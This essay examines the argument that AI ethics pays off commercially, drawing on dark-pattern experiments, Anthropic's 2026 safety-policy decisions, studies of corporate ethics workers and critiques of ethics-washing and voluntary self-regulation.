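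There is also experimental evidence that manipulation increases sales. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered people an identity-protection service. About 11% accepted when the offer was straightforward, 26% when the design used mild tricks and 42% when it used aggressive ones. The aggressive tricks made people angry, so they might well hurt a company later, as Gambelin predicts. The mild ones more than doubled acceptance without much of a backlash.

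When manipulating customers does cost a company money, the law may be the reason. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. It admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement equaled roughly three weeks of Amazon's subscription revenue and resulted from a regulator's lawsuit rather than from customers leaving Prime.

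## Objections to defending ethics by its business benefits

Even if the surveys had proved that AI ethics is profitable, many critics would object to recommending it on those grounds. They write about corporate ethics in general and don't mention Gambelin, so some of their objections apply to her argument better than others.

### When ethics costs money

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child he could easily cheat. Kant points out that the shopkeeper may do this only because honesty is good for business, and thinks such honesty has no moral worth. A more practical worry is that the shopkeeper's reason for honesty disappears as soon as he can cheat the child without anyone finding out.

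The same could happen with Gambelin's banking app. Suppose a bank warns customers who are about to go overdrawn because it expects the warnings to attract new customers. After a year, it has lost more in overdraft fees than the new customers have brought in. If the bank's only reason for the warnings was commercial, it now has reason to switch them off.

The political scientist David Vogel argued in *The Market for Virtue* (2005), his book on corporate social responsibility, that responsible conduct is profitable only for some companies in some circumstances, so markets will produce only a limited amount of it. Gambelin partly agrees, since she expects only some companies to go beyond responsible AI to ethics.

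In the interview with William Blair, Gambelin answered the worry about profit by saying that "you can hold ethics and success in the same hand" and that the two don't need to be opposed. This is probably true, and it is a good answer to someone who thinks ethics always costs money. But the bank still has to decide what to do when ethics and success conflict. Her stronger claim, that ethics by design always produces stronger companies, would answer the objection if it were true, because the bank would never face a lasting conflict. The evidence that manipulative design sells makes that claim hard to believe.

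Gambelin could draw a better reply from her "iterations" essay, where she says the point of ethics is to improve people's lives. On that view profit is an extra reason, and a bank that accepted the main one would keep the warnings and accept slightly lower profits. The business case might still persuade a company to start, after which its staff would come to care about the warnings and its customers would come to expect them. This seems psychologically plausible to me, but it concedes the main point. When ethics reduces profits, only the moral reason remains, and a board that hired an ethicist because ethics is profitable never agreed to act on that reason alone.

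### Anthropic's two decisions

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has an aim close to Gambelin's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company set out to show that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially.

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

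Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. It said that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone. It also said that it had managed the existing safeguards at reasonable cost, but might not be able to do so at higher levels.

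This looks a lot like the bank switching off its warnings, except that Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to keep the most expensive part. But the company also has a moral argument for the change, which is that a careful developer that stops alone may just leave the field to careless ones. Since the moral and commercial arguments both support the change, an outsider can't tell which one led to it.

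Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model seems to be a counterexample. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks to allow time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it behaves in line with human intentions. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is a lot when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also first sold shares to the public only 11 days earlier, so it had new investors to satisfy.

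It's hard to say how much Anthropic sacrificed by delaying the training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but doesn't give a cause. If investors welcomed the delay, Anthropic gave up less than it seems, but if they were buying for some other reason, the rise isn't evidence that caution is good for business.

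A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed to further costly steps, such as moving researchers from improving the models' capabilities to safety work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. That is about what one would expect if ethics and success can go together but don't always.

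Gambelin could borrow Amodei's account of how competition for employees can spread responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Gambelin's argument relies mainly on customers' trust, but skilled employees are scarcer than customers and may know more about what goes on inside a company. Amodei calls the pressure from recruits strong, though he also says that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, a danger he calls very real.

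### Who chooses the values

A company could fund ethics work indefinitely and still leave out the values its critics care about most. *Too Big a Word*, a Data & Society essay from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes four things people in technology mean by "ethics": compliance, legal risk, corporate values and moral justice. Companies have procedures for the first three. Their critics mostly ask about justice, for example whether a gig-work company's business model is acceptable when its workers get no sick leave in a pandemic. The essay argues that a company's ethics staff are among the people least equipped to deal with such questions.

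A delivery company could choose fairness as a value and follow Gambelin's method properly. It would define fairness in detail, ask its couriers about the definition, and design an app that shares out the best-paid routes evenly. The couriers might like the app and still say what they really want is sick pay. Under the method, that counts as useful feedback, and the company decides what to do with it.

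When Byford asked about companies that choose values that are bad for society, Gambelin said these weren't "strategically the right values". In her view, whether a value is right depends on the needs of society as well as those of the company and its market. But calling a harmful value a strategic mistake leaves the company to judge whether it is one, and the company may be doing very well.

Gambelin's best answer is that companies should listen more to their users. She told William Blair that she would locate the "democratic deficit" in AI more in companies that don't talk to their users than in government. Listening to nurses should improve software for nurses, but it doesn't give them a vote on whether their hospital uses the software to employ fewer of them.

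The Data & Society essay partly supports Gambelin. It argues that the goals of justice are probably out of reach without internal procedures, though it also warns that internal ethics work can become "ethics-washing", a show of ethics that hides the need for larger changes. Someone has to turn a demand for fairness into a test that a team runs before launch. Gambelin's method can therefore help a company act on a demand for justice it has already accepted, but it gives the company little reason to accept one that threatens its business.

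Even the people companies hire to work on ethics may have little say. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They found that coworkers were usually friendly to the ethics workers, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted advice that would delay a launch.

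Companies also judged their teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users, which made ethics work hard to reward. Engineers asked what fairness score they needed to reach, but often there was no clear answer. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

Some people in the study felt they were risking their careers by raising problems, and those from marginalised backgrounds often felt this most. One man had started the AI ethics work at his company and left because he thought he would end up as a whistleblower with no protection. The researchers also asked ten product managers at large technology firms about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company.

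This study is small and includes only people who were willing to talk. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The interviews also support some of Gambelin's advice. Ethics workers had better experiences when teams consulted them early in a product's design, and one said that engineers had feared fairness changes would make models less accurate, but in practice they didn't.

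Gambelin thinks outside consultants avoid much of this because they aren't trying to win a promotion or a bigger budget. She has a point, since a consultant who annoys a product manager loses one client at most. But a consultant has no more power than an employee to stop a launch, and the company she advises also pays her.

### Ethics as a product

In *Economies of Virtue* (2022), a collection of essays and interviews, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues argue that ethics has become something people buy and sell. Technology companies fund research, sponsor conferences and hire ethicists, and get a better reputation in return. The editors think companies value this ethics only while it requires little change, and stop wanting it once it challenges how they make money.

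Their example is Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google and left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Rodrigo Ochigame, who worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab as a graduate student, goes further in a chapter of the collection, arguing that companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid regulation.

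Gambelin seems an obvious target because her firm sells "Ethics as a Service". She told Byford that many of her clients work in highly sensitive markets and hire her because they are afraid of ending up in the news for getting AI wrong. Any client would welcome the results she has described in public, such as a prevented lawsuit and more confident employees. None of them involves a client giving up a profitable product on her advice, which would be the best evidence against the editors' theory.

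Still, a frightened company may fix real problems, and the people affected benefit whatever its motive. Charging for advice also doesn't make the advice wrong. Companies pay their auditors, and most people don't think audits are useless. But the law requires large companies to have audits, sets standards for them, and lets regulators punish auditors who approve false accounts. An ethics consultant usually works without any of this. The client can ignore the advice, keep it secret, and still tell the public that it consulted an ethicist.

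The editors avoid blaming individuals. They accept that industry money has paid for a lot of good independent research, and they admit that their own project began with a small grant and the realisation that AI ethics was easy to get funded. Gambelin deserves the same fairness. Her income is a reason to check her claims about business benefits, and she seems to recognise this when she calls herself biased, but it doesn't show that she is insincere.

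Ochigame's charge fits Gambelin much less well. She told Byford that she was excited about the EU AI Act and that it had created "a very clear market for AI governance work". New laws create work for people in her field, so she has little commercial reason to want them delayed. A client might still use her advice to argue against regulation, telling lawmakers that it already has its ethics under control.

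### Good intentions and power

The technologist Robin Berjon worries more about sincere companies than cynical ones. His *Ethicswishing* opens with several statements that sound like a technology company's promises to be ethical and responsible, before he reveals that they came from the tobacco company Philip Morris. He thinks many people who defended smoking acted in good faith. "Ethicswishing" is his name for the belief that a commitment to being ethical makes technologists well equipped to build technology for social good.

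Berjon argues that powerful people lose touch with the effects of their decisions because the people affected cannot make them listen. They can be sincere and still never learn that they are wrong. He also describes "reserve control", where an organisation could dominate others but chooses not to. He expects this restraint to wear away unless something outside the organisation enforces it.

The banking app is a good example of reserve control. Customers choose which warnings they get, but as long as the bank can change the app, their control depends on the bank's goodwill. The bank's living definitions of values have the same weakness.

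I think Berjon goes too far when he calls non-binding values useless. Anthropic says that its voluntary policy led it to develop better filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. These policies also informed later laws in California, New York and the EU. But Anthropic dropped the policy's most demanding part, the pledge to pause, and describes some of its new safety goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It will publish its progress on them, so the public can at least see when it falls short. That is a weaker check than Berjon wants, and Anthropic can still change the goals.

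Byford raised a version of this problem when he and Gambelin discussed manipulative design, asking whether companies could misuse her process in the same way. She said they definitely could, since people can corrupt any process. But she isn't writing for people with bad intentions, and she said it was "not my job to catch the ill actors". She leaves that to regulators and nonprofits, and works with companies that want to build something better.

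This is a reasonable division of labour for a consultant. A doctor who helps patients quit smoking doesn't also have to police tobacco advertising. But it doesn't really answer Berjon, because his sincere tobacco employees would have counted as willing clients. A willing company can also become much less willing after a new rival appears or profits fall. Regulators therefore have to watch the willing companies as well as the bad ones.

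If Gambelin leaves bad actors to regulators, her argument depends on having regulators who can stop them. Otherwise, companies that act ethically bear costs that their competitors avoid. In Britain, for example, the competition authority has required banks since 2018 to alert customers before charging them for an unarranged overdraft, which gives them time to pay money in. A bank there no longer gains an advantage over its rivals by failing to warn customers.

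Amodei has reached a similar conclusion from inside a company. In the essay that announced the delay, he asks for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI develops, and he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, trusts him less and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. But he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can push companies towards harm, and thinks regulation can change those incentives.

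Gambelin can accept all of this, since she already treats the law as a minimum. But she can't argue that companies' voluntary ethics make the law unnecessary. Ethics by design can help with the questions a law leaves open, but it doesn't protect customers from a bank that isn't interested in it.

### Getting a hearing and a budget

Another practical defence of business language is that people in companies listen to it. One ethics worker in the study by Ali and colleagues very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She told them she was there to help them make a better product, because in her experience everyone could support that. Other ethics workers needed money to replace a bad dataset, or staff time to test a model for bias. If talking about product quality gets them these things, users may get a fairer product that nobody would have funded for ethical reasons.

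But people who put a moral concern in business language may then have to prove it in business terms. An intern in the same study worked for a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it, the company's default was to keep increasing engagement.

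Gambelin's habit of moving a stuck ethical dispute into ordinary business practice carries the same risk, and critics could cite it against her. She told Byford that it gets clients "unstuck" from "sticky ethical conversations". Suppose a lender is arguing about whether to use applicants' postcodes, which help predict who will repay but can stand in for race. Gambelin might have the lender first decide who is responsible for the model, how to test it and who can stop its release. These steps are sensible, and the tests could show how much using postcodes harms particular groups, which would make the original dispute easier to settle.

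Whether the lender returns to the ethical decision, as Gambelin intends, probably depends on what it does with the product in the meantime. Moving the conversation has helped if the lender keeps the postcodes out of the model until it has decided. But if it launches the model with the postcodes in and plans to revisit the question later, it has already made the decision, and the rejected applicants will bear the consequences.
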